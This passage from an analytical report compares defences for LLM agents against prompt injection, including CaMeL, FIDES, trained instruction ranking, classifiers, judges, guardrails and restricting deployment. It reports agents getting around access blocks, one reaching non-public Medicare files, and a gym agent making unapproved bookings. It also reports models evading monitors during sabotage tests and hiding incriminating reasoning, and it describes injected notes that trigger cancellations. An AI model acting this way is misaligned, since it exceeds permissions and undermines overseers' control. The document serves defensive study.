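|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 42.9% |

With o1, the checks cut the ordinary agent's average utility across the four environments from 84% to 44%, and FIDES raised it to 61%. With GPT-4o, FIDES averaged only 50%, partly because that model often mixed up the variables. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better on travel and office work. Banking and Slack have much less room for improvement, because the number of tasks FIDES completed there with o1 was already close to the number that have a fixed plan. To do much better in those two environments, the agent would have to act on untrusted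 text.

For CaMeL, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, provide an independent test with GPT-4o:

| Measure | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 15.62% | 1.21% |
| Attack success, ASB | 31.04% | 7.15% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 2.66% | 0% |
| Utility, AgentDojo | 80.41% | 59.79% |

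These figures probably understate how secure CaMeL can be, because the researchers turned off every part that needs manual configuration. A company that wrote careful policies for its own tools should do better. But some failures were in the isolation itself, as when untrusted text reached the privileged model through an error message. A proof about the design doesn't protect against gaps like this in the implementation.

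The loss of utility varied widely between types of task. CaMeL completed 72.5% of the office tasks, close to the undefended agent's 75%, but only 25% of the travel tasks, where the undefended agent completed 70%. CaMeL took about three and a half times as long on average but used 37% fewer tokens.

Other estimates of CaMeL's utility vary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo, but it doesn't name the model, and its citation leads to a different paper. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks (51%). There were no attacks in those runs, and many of the failures were blocked plans. Others were bad plans, which a stronger model might have avoided.

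### Checking the plan before it runs

Writing the plan as code also lets software analyse it before the agent acts. Christodorescu and colleagues see this as a way to give agents the kind of meaningful layer at which security engineers normally enforce rules.

CaMeL's own policies don't make much use of this, since the interpreter evaluates them one call at a time as the program runs. They can stop a bad call but can't easily detect that a necessary one is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. If the agent opens a ticket and then stops, it breaks this rule without making a forbidden call.

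Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points in the program and the possible moves between them. A program called a model checker then tests whether every path through the map obeys rules written in temporal logic. The main operators are:

- **AG p**, which means that p is true at every point on every path.
- **AF p**, which means that every path eventually reaches a point where p is true.

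An airline that owes a refund on every cancellation could write

AG(cancel ⇒ AF refund).

Suppose the privileged model writes a plan with one branch for economy tickets and another for business tickets, and leaves the refund out of the business branch. The model checker finds the path with no refund. The software describes this path to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan. All of this happens before the agent cancels anything.

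The researchers tested CaMeLoT on seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. It caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express well, so the result shows what the rule language can do but not how often agents make such mistakes. On AgentDojo, CaMeLoT could check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in advance. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a file, so CaMeL still has to check them.

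CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request. A language model picks from a fixed set of forms, such as "this action must happen" or "this action must come before that one", and ordinary code turns its choices into temporal logic. The model identified exactly the required actions in 85 of 97 AgentDojo tasks. In the other 12, the checker could enforce something the user didn't want.

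Checking in advance also produces false alarms. CaMeLoT treats data of uncertain origin as untrusted and ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so it rejects some safe plans. In one example from the paper, it rejects a plan to look up Bob's address in a channel and send him a message, even though there is no attack. CaMeLoT also treats tools as black boxes, so a plan with a refund in every branch satisfies the airline's rule even though the refund can still fail when the agent tries to issue it.

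### Objections from companies

Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, examine what would stop a large company from using CaMeL. Their main objections are these:

- **The user's request may be hostile.** An attacker can persuade an employee to paste a harmful prompt into the agent, and CaMeL treats the prompt as trusted. Tallam and Miller would screen requests for suspicious phrases, but such filters are easy to evade.
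- **CaMeL doesn't check what it shows people.** A PDF might contain a hidden line asking the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the line ends up in the summary, an employee may do what the agent couldn't.
- **A program's behaviour can leak secrets.** If a plan fetches a public web page once for each name on a confidential list, the page's owner can count the names. Errors and timing can leak information too.
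- **Policies are hard to maintain.** A company with hundreds of tools would need a Python function for each, and these are likely to become inconsistent. Tallam and Miller recommend keeping the rules in a central policy engine.
- **Two models take longer.** At one or two seconds per call, reading ten emails separately can take more than ten seconds, which is too slow for a customer waiting in a chat.

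They also suggest relaxing the rules for low-risk actions, in tiers much like Assaraf's. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin, and the numbers are less useful than the list of problems. The savings they report come from "internal tests" whose data they don't give, and their claim that such tiers preserve over 90% of legitimate work comes from a different kind of system.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

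The biggest objection is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising an issue in a software project and discovering that the issue depends on another one. A helpful agent summarises both, although the user never mentioned the second. For other requests, such as "pay the bill in this file" or "do the tasks on my to-do list", the plan depends almost entirely on the data.

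Ji and colleagues attribute CaMeL's loss of utility to its plan being fixed once the privileged model has written it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues more generally that building the two-model split into an agent's architecture is too rigid. Designers can loosen the separation in several ways, but each has a drawback.

The simplest approach is to write the plan's branches in advance. A plan can specify that the agent books a hotel if its rating is above 4 and otherwise stops. This works when the privileged model can predict the possibilities, which it can't do for a to-do list it hasn't processed.

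Another option is to let the planning model see only a very limited answer. In FIDES, the quarantined model can be restricted to answering yes or no to a question such as "Do these emails contain a meeting request?" A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an injected instruction. An attacker can still control the answer, for instance with fake hotel reviews. Costa and colleagues did not include the mechanism that enforces these limits in their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need it, so the tests don't show how much utility it would recover.

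FIDES also lets the model read untrusted text in full, but the context then becomes untrusted and the agent loses access to its consequential tools. The agent can still answer a question this way, but it can't pay a bill, because it has to read the bill first and then can't make the payment. This caused many of the banking failures in the tests.

The remaining option is to ask a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with an agent called Prudentia, whose model is given the policies and tries to plan within them. When the agent needs untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text itself, which makes it trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving the ten separate approvals FIDES would need.

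Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual measure of utility is unfair to these systems. They define

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k human approvals ÷ all tasks.

Earlier evaluations compared protected agents at k = 0 with undefended agents that faced no limit. Real products don't give agents that much freedom. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, asks the user before any tool call that does more than read. Some of the tasks FIDES failed in the table above would therefore have needed only the user's approval.

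On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions overall. It needed no interventions on another benchmark, WASP, but no WASP task requires a plan that depends on the data.

Endorsement relies heavily on the user's judgment. If the email with ten tasks also contains an injected eleventh, endorsing the email gives the injected task the same authority as the rest. Approving each task separately would be tedious, but the user would see the malicious action before it happened. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve them, so their results don't show how often people would endorse a malicious email.

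## The case for trained models and learned guardrails, alone or layered with rules

A person who reads an email with ten ordinary tasks and a malicious eleventh will often notice that the last one is odd. FIDES can't detect this, because its labels record who could have written the text, not what it means. Supporters of learned defences think models can learn to make such judgements.

Advocates of trained models and learned guardrails point out that the same tool call can be right or wrong depending on context. A program that compares database fields can't easily tell from a conversation whether a customer really wants to cancel next week's trip.

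People who write rules also have to anticipate the task. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a learned defence that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. They argue that rules are hard to scale across many different agents and often miss attacks that are new or depend on context.

Models are also getting better at following instructions. Hong and colleagues' airline agent broke fewer rules with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent examples. In one set of tests, models worked in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. Adding a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut the rates to 8.0% and 3.0%.

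Another test began just after a model had met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, though most of the situations were low-stakes. A rule can block one route, but the model's training affects whether the agent searches for another. The PocketOS agent, for example, looked for another token when it hit a credentials mismatch.

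### Training a model to rank instructions

The most direct approach is to train the model to give instructions different weight depending on where they come from. Typically, the airline's instructions outrank the customer's, and text in tool results has no authority of its own. Pal and colleagues list three methods of this kind: the Instruction Hierarchy, StruQ and SecAlign. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which works roughly like this:

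1. Developers write a context that contains a genuine request and an injected one. For example, a customer asks for a summary of her booking, and a note on the booking asks the agent to cancel it.
2. They pair a good response, the summary, with a bad one, a call to `cancel_ticket`.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the good response more likely and the bad one less likely.
4. The developers repeat this with many other examples, so that the model learns the general distinction.

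OpenAI tests for two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the operator, as when a passenger tells the agent to ignore the refund policy. In an indirect attack, a third party's text redirects the agent beyond what the user asked for, so a model may still follow a to-do list if the user asked it to. FIDES would allow that only with someone's approval. But ranking instructions doesn't help with a note that falsely claims the customer agreed to a cancellation by phone, because the note contains no instruction.

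Developers need many attacks to train models on. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI used it to train Astra while trying to preserve the model's ability to do legitimate tasks, because a model that ignored every tool result would resist all injections but couldn't do useful work. More attacks don't always help, since a large collection may consist mostly of repeats of the same attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

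### Classifiers and model judges

Developers can also put learned checks around the model. In many of its products, Anthropic runs classifiers called probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Other classifiers examine the agent's replies or its proposed tool calls.

A model judge is a second language model that decides whether a proposed action is acceptable. OpenAI uses one, called Auto-review, in its programming agent Codex. Ordinary software confines most of the agent's commands to a sandbox, an area where they can do little damage. Auto-review evaluates certain commands that would run outside it. If it rejects a command, it returns an instruction not to attempt anything substantially similar. In tests that began with such a rejection, Sol attempted to get around it in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar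 command, and Astra did so in none.

A judge can use information beyond the proposed action. Pal and colleagues describe MELON, which runs the agent twice. In the airline example, the agent first reads the note while working on the customer's request for a summary, and proposes a cancellation. MELON then runs the agent again with the same note but a neutral request in place of the customer's. If the agent proposes the cancellation again, the note probably caused it, so MELON flags an injection.

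This is a clever use of replay, but it will probably miss attacks that depend on the user's request. When the contractor put his own address in the meeting notes, the agent had a reason to email him only because the user had asked it to send the budget, so a neutral request wouldn't produce the same email.

Some judges also read the agent's written reasoning, but catching misbehavior this way may get harder as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

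### Predicting where an action leads

Most of these checks block an action when they detect a problem, but blocking is safe only if doing nothing is safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle at high speed, where an agent can cause a crash by refusing to steer. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, predicts where a proposed action will lead and substitutes a safer one if necessary.

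The method comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and robots. The designer first defines failure as a set of states of the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget. A function ℓ(s) then measures how far state s is from failure, and it is negative when failure has occurred. For a shopping agent,

ℓ = budget − total price of the cart.

The safety value of a situation z is the smallest margin the agent will reach if it does everything possible to avoid failure:

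V(z) = max over all strategies of (min over all future times t of ℓ(sₜ)).

If V(z) is negative, the agent can't avoid failure. Q(z, a) is the same quantity as V(z), except that the agent takes action a first and does its best afterwards. ReGuard allows action a if Q(z, a) is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

Suppose a cart contains items at $40, $35, $20 and $15. The agent can remove only two items before checkout, when the total must be within a $50 budget. It proposes removing the $15 item. The best it could then do is remove the $40 item, which would leave $55, so Q is −5 and ReGuard replaces the action. The replacement could be to remove the $40 item, because removing the $35 item next would bring the total to $35, a margin of $15. A guardrail that looked only one step ahead might have accepted the original action because it lowers the total.

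Nobody can calculate Q exactly for most real tasks, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate it by trial and error in a simulator. Failure is explicitly defined, but ReGuard learned to predict it, so the formulas don't guarantee that its predictions will be right.

They tested it in three simulated settings:

- **Driving.** ReGuard steered a car past obstacles using written descriptions of the road. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A guardrail with direct access to the car's true position managed 85.2%.
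- **Shopping.** ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within a $50 budget. GPT-4o did equally well without special training.
- **Advice to a driver.** A language model played the driver, and ReGuard gave advice when it predicted danger. The share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. The researchers had told ReGuard the correct steering action, so this tested only whether its advice could persuade the driver.

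In another driving test, the car had the fewest failures with a guardrail that could only stop it, but it reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail. This supports the argument for guardrails that help an agent recover rather than only refuse its actions.

ReGuard's predictions were less impressive than its driving. It correctly classified 99% of safe actions but only 56% of unsafe ones, because it overestimated its own ability to recover. Pandya and colleagues describe the driving setting as a standard toy problem and acknowledge that many agent tasks have no simulator that reliably shows when harm has occurred. An airline could simulate refunds and seat availability, but it would struggle to simulate whether a customer really wanted a cancellation. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of failure, so a company can't yet adjust it without retraining the guardrail.

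### Persona Guardrail at Uber

Uber's Persona Guardrail, which Pal and colleagues described in October 2026, checks whether a conversation stays within an agent's job. For example, a ride-booking assistant shouldn't give medical advice.

For each agent, Uber keeps a plain-language list of the requests and replies it permits. A language model drafts the list by analysing the agent's code and tools. The guardrail then runs on real conversations without blocking anything, and developers add legitimate requests that are missing from the draft. A person reviews every version before it takes effect. Once the guardrail is active, another language model checks the customer's message against the list before the agent starts, and later checks the agent's final reply. Each time, it outputs one word, "allow" or "block".

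Pal and colleagues tested different kinds of lists on messages to AI agents for office work, Slack, banking and travel. Some messages were attacks, and others were out of scope, such as a hotel request sent to a banking agent.

| What the classifier was given | Bad messages allowed | Legitimate messages blocked | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
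| A list of permitted requests and replies | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| The same list after one revision | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| A list of forbidden requests and replies | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| The revised list plus the forbidden list | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

The pattern resembles the case for default-deny in policy engines, which is that a list of forbidden things can't cover everything an agent shouldn't do. The researchers revised the permitted list by studying errors on the benchmark, which probably makes the 4.7% look somewhat better than it should. They report that in production the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. These are Uber's own figures, but they come from real traffic, which is rare in this field.

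Persona Guardrail doesn't check tool calls and wasn't designed to stop indirect injection, so it would do little about the note that leads the agent to cancel a holiday. The customer's request for a summary is harmless, so the guardrail lets it through. The agent then reads the note and cancels the trip. Even if the guardrail blocks the agent's final reply, the booking is already cancelled by then. Pal and colleagues plan to add checks on tool calls.

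### Injection rates in 2026

Much of the recent evidence on injection comes from tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. It ran a public competition to attack leading models in 28 scenarios. A successful attack caused irreversible harm, such as deleted data or an unauthorised payment. Gray Swan built the resulting benchmark with AI developers and government institutes in the UK and US.

The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, and from OpenAI's card for Astra, published in September.

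| Test and who ran it | Conditions | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, run by Anthropic | 1,130 attacks, success within 15 attempts, no added safeguards | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, run by Gray Swan with OpenAI | 1,810 attacks, success within 15 attempts, safeguards on | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Coding test, run by Anthropic with Gray Swan's automated attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each, success per attempt, no added safeguards | Opus 4.8: 7.03% | Opus 5: 0.56% |
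| Computer-use test, run by Anthropic with the same tool | 14 scenarios, otherwise as above | Opus 4.8: 7.14% | Opus 5: 0.54% |

The Claude figures in the last two rows are for models that reason before they answer. On OpenAI's own automated test of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

The two benchmark results don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra, because the sets of attacks differed. Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's run and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and all of them show large improvements. An older result also suggests improvement. According to VentureBeat, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test in February, which would be 11 of 14 scenarios. In July, the attacker succeeded in only one of 14 against Opus 5, although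 the two tests may not have been identical.

Failures also cluster in certain scenarios. If each attempt in the coding test had independently had a 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. It actually succeeded in 13. An airline's agent could therefore resist nearly all attacks in most situations but fail repeatedly in a few. With probes switched on, the number of coding scenarios with a successful attack fell from 13 to four.

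Anthropic's best result is for web browsing, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. The headline goes too far, because even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with zero successes at the usual 95% confidence level.

Gray Swan has since published its own comparison of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are openly available. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An airline that holds its model's weights to make investigations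 easier may therefore have to accept much weaker resistance to injection, and would then need stronger checks outside the model.

### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to learned defences is that ones which score well on fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

Anthropic accepts this criticism of fixed tests, so it uses attackers that refine their approach. It argues that its own tests give attackers two advantages they usually lack in practice, because they can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times unnoticed. That is a fair point, but the coding test was easier on Opus 5 in one respect, because the automated attacker had learned from earlier models and didn't adapt to Opus 5 itself. Anthropic had also not yet started the bug bounty in which outsiders would attack the new model directly.

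Supporters can also reply that a defence doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) concedes that preventing injection is impossible in general, but argues that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The benefit is easy to calculate when each successful attack does a limited amount of damage:

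expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × average loss.

If strangers plant 10,000 malicious notes in a year and each wrongful cancellation costs the airline $400, a 3% success rate leads to 300 cancellations and a loss of $120,000. Cutting the rate to 0.2% reduces that to 20 cancellations and $8,000. Any reasonable airline would accept that improvement, even though 20 customers would still lose their bookings.

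The reply is weaker when one successful attack can ruin a company, because a persistent attacker has a good chance of succeeding eventually even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

### Combining learned defences with rules

Many developers and security teams therefore combine both approaches. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, which includes carefully written prompts, a technique for marking untrusted text, classifiers and the label-based system FIDES. Improved models still need permission checks in code and human approval of high-risk actions, both of which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends.

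For the airline, the layers would divide the work like this:

| Layer | Failures it should catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Most injected instructions, and most temptations to work around a block | Rare failures that an attacker can search for |
| Classifier on incoming text | Notes that look like instructions to the agent | False claims that contain no instruction |
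| Rules on tool calls | Every call the rules forbid, whatever the model has read | Harmful calls that the rules permit |
| Judge of proposed actions | Permitted calls that don't fit the customer's request | Calls that the judge misunderstands |
| Customer confirmation | Unwanted cancellations that passed the other checks | Cancellations that the customer approves without reading |

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. The chance that an attack passes both is

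P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If one layer misses 5% of attacks and a second misses 10%, 0.5% get past both when their errors are independent. But if the second misses everything the first misses, 5% get past both, so the second layer adds no protection. Anthropic's auto mode combines probes on incoming text with a classifier on outgoing tool calls, and Anthropic says an attacker has to defeat the two independently. They act at different points, but this doesn't prove that their errors are independent. iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warning about long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A passage that fools one model could well fool another.

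A coded check such as the flown-flight rule is a better complement to a model, because wording that misleads a model has no effect on the check. A judge model can flag a cancellation that satisfies every rule but has nothing to do with the customer's request.

The company also has to decide whether the judge can override the rules. If an action needs approval from both, an attacker who fools the judge still can't do anything the rules forbid, but each layer also blocks some legitimate work. Auto-review in Codex, by contrast, can approve certain commands to run outside the sandbox. This makes the agent more useful, but an attacker who fools the judge also gets past the sandbox. An airline could reasonably let the judge override the rules for an unusual seat change, but not for refunds or cancellations.

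## The case for restricting where agents are used

The defences described so far all apply once the airline has decided to let an agent handle cancellations. Some people question that decision because they think certain tasks shouldn't go to an opaque agent, whatever checks surround it. David C has similarly remarked that some systems may be a poor use of a language model.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the greater the risks to people. It recommends against building agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits, and in favor of systems that leave a person some control. An airline agent with a fixed list of tools is only semi-autonomous by that definition, so the argument doesn't settle whether such an agent should be allowed to cancel tickets.

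### Guidance from six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers more ordinary agents. The Directorate wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the US and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario:

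| Risk | What goes wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool, inherits a procurement agent's access and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | Developers set the system up insecurely | A support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components |
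| Behaviour | An agent acts in unintended ways, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks a patching agent to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand each other unclear tasks until the system strains, then accept invented outputs as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and the scattered logs don't show which one caused it |

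Most of these scenarios support better checks as much as they support restriction. The patching agent could delete the logs only because its permissions allowed it, and the agencies recommend many controls for such problems. Their case for restriction depends more on how little anyone can verify about agents. They warn that agents may behave differently when evaluated, and that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

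The agencies also want organisations to consider alternatives to agents, including dropping low-value processes. An airline might find that most customers who want to cancel need only a button on its website.

The advice isn't entirely consistent. The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk tasks, but they also explain how to get human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. A July statement from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand as their confidence grows. The restriction to low-risk tasks is probably best read as advice for now.

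### Reversible and low-stakes work

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) describes an agent that helps software engineers investigate incidents. It writes bug reports for the engineers to review, but it can't modify the live system. A bad report wastes some of an engineer's time. The company enforces this limit in software by giving the agent access through an intermediate layer that hides the details of the live system.

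Giving an agent a harmless task is much weaker protection. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an agent whose user wanted to book gym classes. The agent made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports a similar failure during routine research. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines in an Australian government statistics portal. When the portal refused it some information, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

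Almost any list would have classed both tasks as low-risk. The Medicare agent was only trying to read, so an instruction to stick to reading wouldn't have helped either. A company should therefore judge the stakes by the worst an agent could do with its access, and enforce the limits outside the model.

Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. An airline can restore a wrongly cancelled booking after five minutes, but perhaps not after it has sold the seat to someone else.

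### Fixed workflows

In a fixed workflow, a developer writes the sequence of steps in advance and the model only fills in some of them. A simple refund workflow might look like this:

```
def handle_message(message, session):
    request = ask_model("Refund or something else?", message)
    if request != "refund":
        return send_to_staff(message)
    ticket_id = ask_model("Which ticket number?", message)
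    ticket = database.get(ticket_id)
    if ticket.user != session.user or not refund_due(ticket):
        return "We can't refund this ticket."
    if customer_confirms(ticket):
        database.refund(ticket)
```

The model only classifies the message and finds the ticket number. It can get either wrong, but it can't skip the ownership check or decide to cancel a different trip. No step reads the notes on the booking, so an injected note has no effect. If each model call has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in two calls is about 2%, compared with 39.5% for an agent that makes 50 calls.

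Many companies already work this way. Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents in 2025 and found that 16 used structured workflows. One of these agents helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change the order.

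Salesforce, which sells business software, moved its agent product Agentforce in this direction. In *Agentforce’s Agent Graph*, an October 2025 interview, Mui, the executive in charge of the product's engineering, explains that agents lost track of their goal when customers changed the subject. An agent helping someone fill in a home builder's inquiry form might fail to return to it after a question about the weather in Austin. The newer design represents a business process as a graph of steps and records the current step outside the model.

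The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Salesforce gives the example of an agent that follows its instructions 95% of the time, and says a 5% failure rate on order returns is a dealbreaker for most companies.

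Salesforce disputes that it has lost trust in the models. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* quotes another executive, Madhav Thattai, as saying the company still uses the models for conversation and flexible reasoning but wants fixed logic where accuracy matters. Parulekar argues much the same in Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025). Both sides describe the same move towards fixed steps and differ mostly in tone. Salesforce sells the new design and hasn't backed these accounts with error rates from before and after the change, so its experience doesn't show how much the design helps.

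### Leaving the decision to an ordinary program

A company can also keep the model for conversation but not let it make a particular decision. Mui, in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, describes a test of an early refund agent in which an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to pay. In the current design, the model still chooses how to ask for the order number, but an ordinary function checks the customer's identity, and the refund can't go ahead until that function returns success.

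Mui suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate, from none in an identity check to plenty in a friendly greeting. He also warns that rigid decision trees break when customers phrase a request in an unexpected way, which is a good reason to let a model interpret the wording.

An interpretable model, one whose whole calculation a person can follow, could handle some decisions that are too complicated for a single yes-or-no check. To decide on goodwill payments, for example, the airline could give two points for a delay of over three hours and one for a missed connection, and pay anyone with three. A passenger could recalculate the score and challenge it. The score would not count a missed funeral unless somebody had included that in the model. And if a language model extracted the facts from the passenger's complaint, its mistakes would still affect the payment.

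### The cost of restriction

An obvious objection to restrictions is that they sacrifice much of agents' usefulness. Suppose a cancellation costs the airline $9 with a clerk and $1 with an agent, and the agent wrongly cancels one booking in 500 at a cost of $400. The mistakes add an average of 80 cents per cancellation, so the agent is $7.20 cheaper even if the clerk never makes a mistake. The airline would need another reason to restrict the agent, such as doubt about the one-in-500 estimate or losses to customers that the $400 leaves out.

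In Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed systems, 80% of respondents said they had built agents to increase productivity. Of those who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred agents to other software or to people doing the work. But most of these systems were already restricted, with 68% running for at most ten steps before a person intervened. So companies can apparently get substantial benefits from restricted agents. The survey doesn't show how much more they would gain from looser limits, and today's stronger models might manage longer tasks.

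The objection is more serious in cyber defence. The Australian Signals Directorate expects agents to become a "force multiplier" for defenders, whose work often involves sensitive systems. A strict rule against using agents for sensitive tasks would keep defenders from using them on those systems, while attackers would ignore it. Agents that can analyse logs but not change anything are a reasonable compromise, though they would still have access to sensitive data.

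Restrictions can also lead employees to use agents without the company's knowledge. If the airline bans agents, an employee with a backlog of refunds might paste customers' records into a personal account with another service. The airline would then have no logs of that use and no control over the tools. A ban is more likely to work if the company also offers an approved tool that does most of what employees want.

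Competition creates a similar problem. An airline that keeps clerks to handle cancellations pays more than a rival that doesn't, and the rival may not suffer a serious failure for years. But some customers demand reliability, so Salesforce can advertise fixed logic as an advantage. Where customers can't tell a careful company from a careless one, a rule that applies to every airline would reduce the pressure to save money at the expense of reliability.

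### A choice for regulators

In the University of Pavia policy brief *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) examines what such a rule might look like under the EU AI Act. The Act treats AI systems largely as products. A company must identify the risks of a high-risk system from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuses.

Faroldi argues that this approach fails for general agents. A purpose such as "helping users" is too broad to derive a list of risks from. An agent can also combine actions in ways its developer never imagined, and change the probability of harm by acting on its surroundings. He therefore proposes that regulators either restrict agents to settings narrow enough for ordinary risk assessment or develop rules that treat sufficiently autonomous agents more like subjects of law than like products.

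For narrow settings, he proposes measuring how likely an agent is to break specified constraints. A simplified version is

risk = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the agent breaks constraint i and cᵢ is the cost of breaking it. If an airline agent wrongly cancels a trip in 0.1% of conversations at a cost of $400, and reveals another passenger's data in 0.02% at a cost of $5,000, the risk is $0.40 + $1.00 = $1.40 per conversation. Faroldi accepts that this works only in a fairly closed setting where someone can estimate the probabilities. Determined attackers make that harder even for a narrow agent.

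For general agents, he points out that the law controls people by giving them duties they are expected to treat as reasons, not by listing everything they might do wrong. He thinks developers could design agents that respond to legal norms in the same way, and he considers the two paths complementary.

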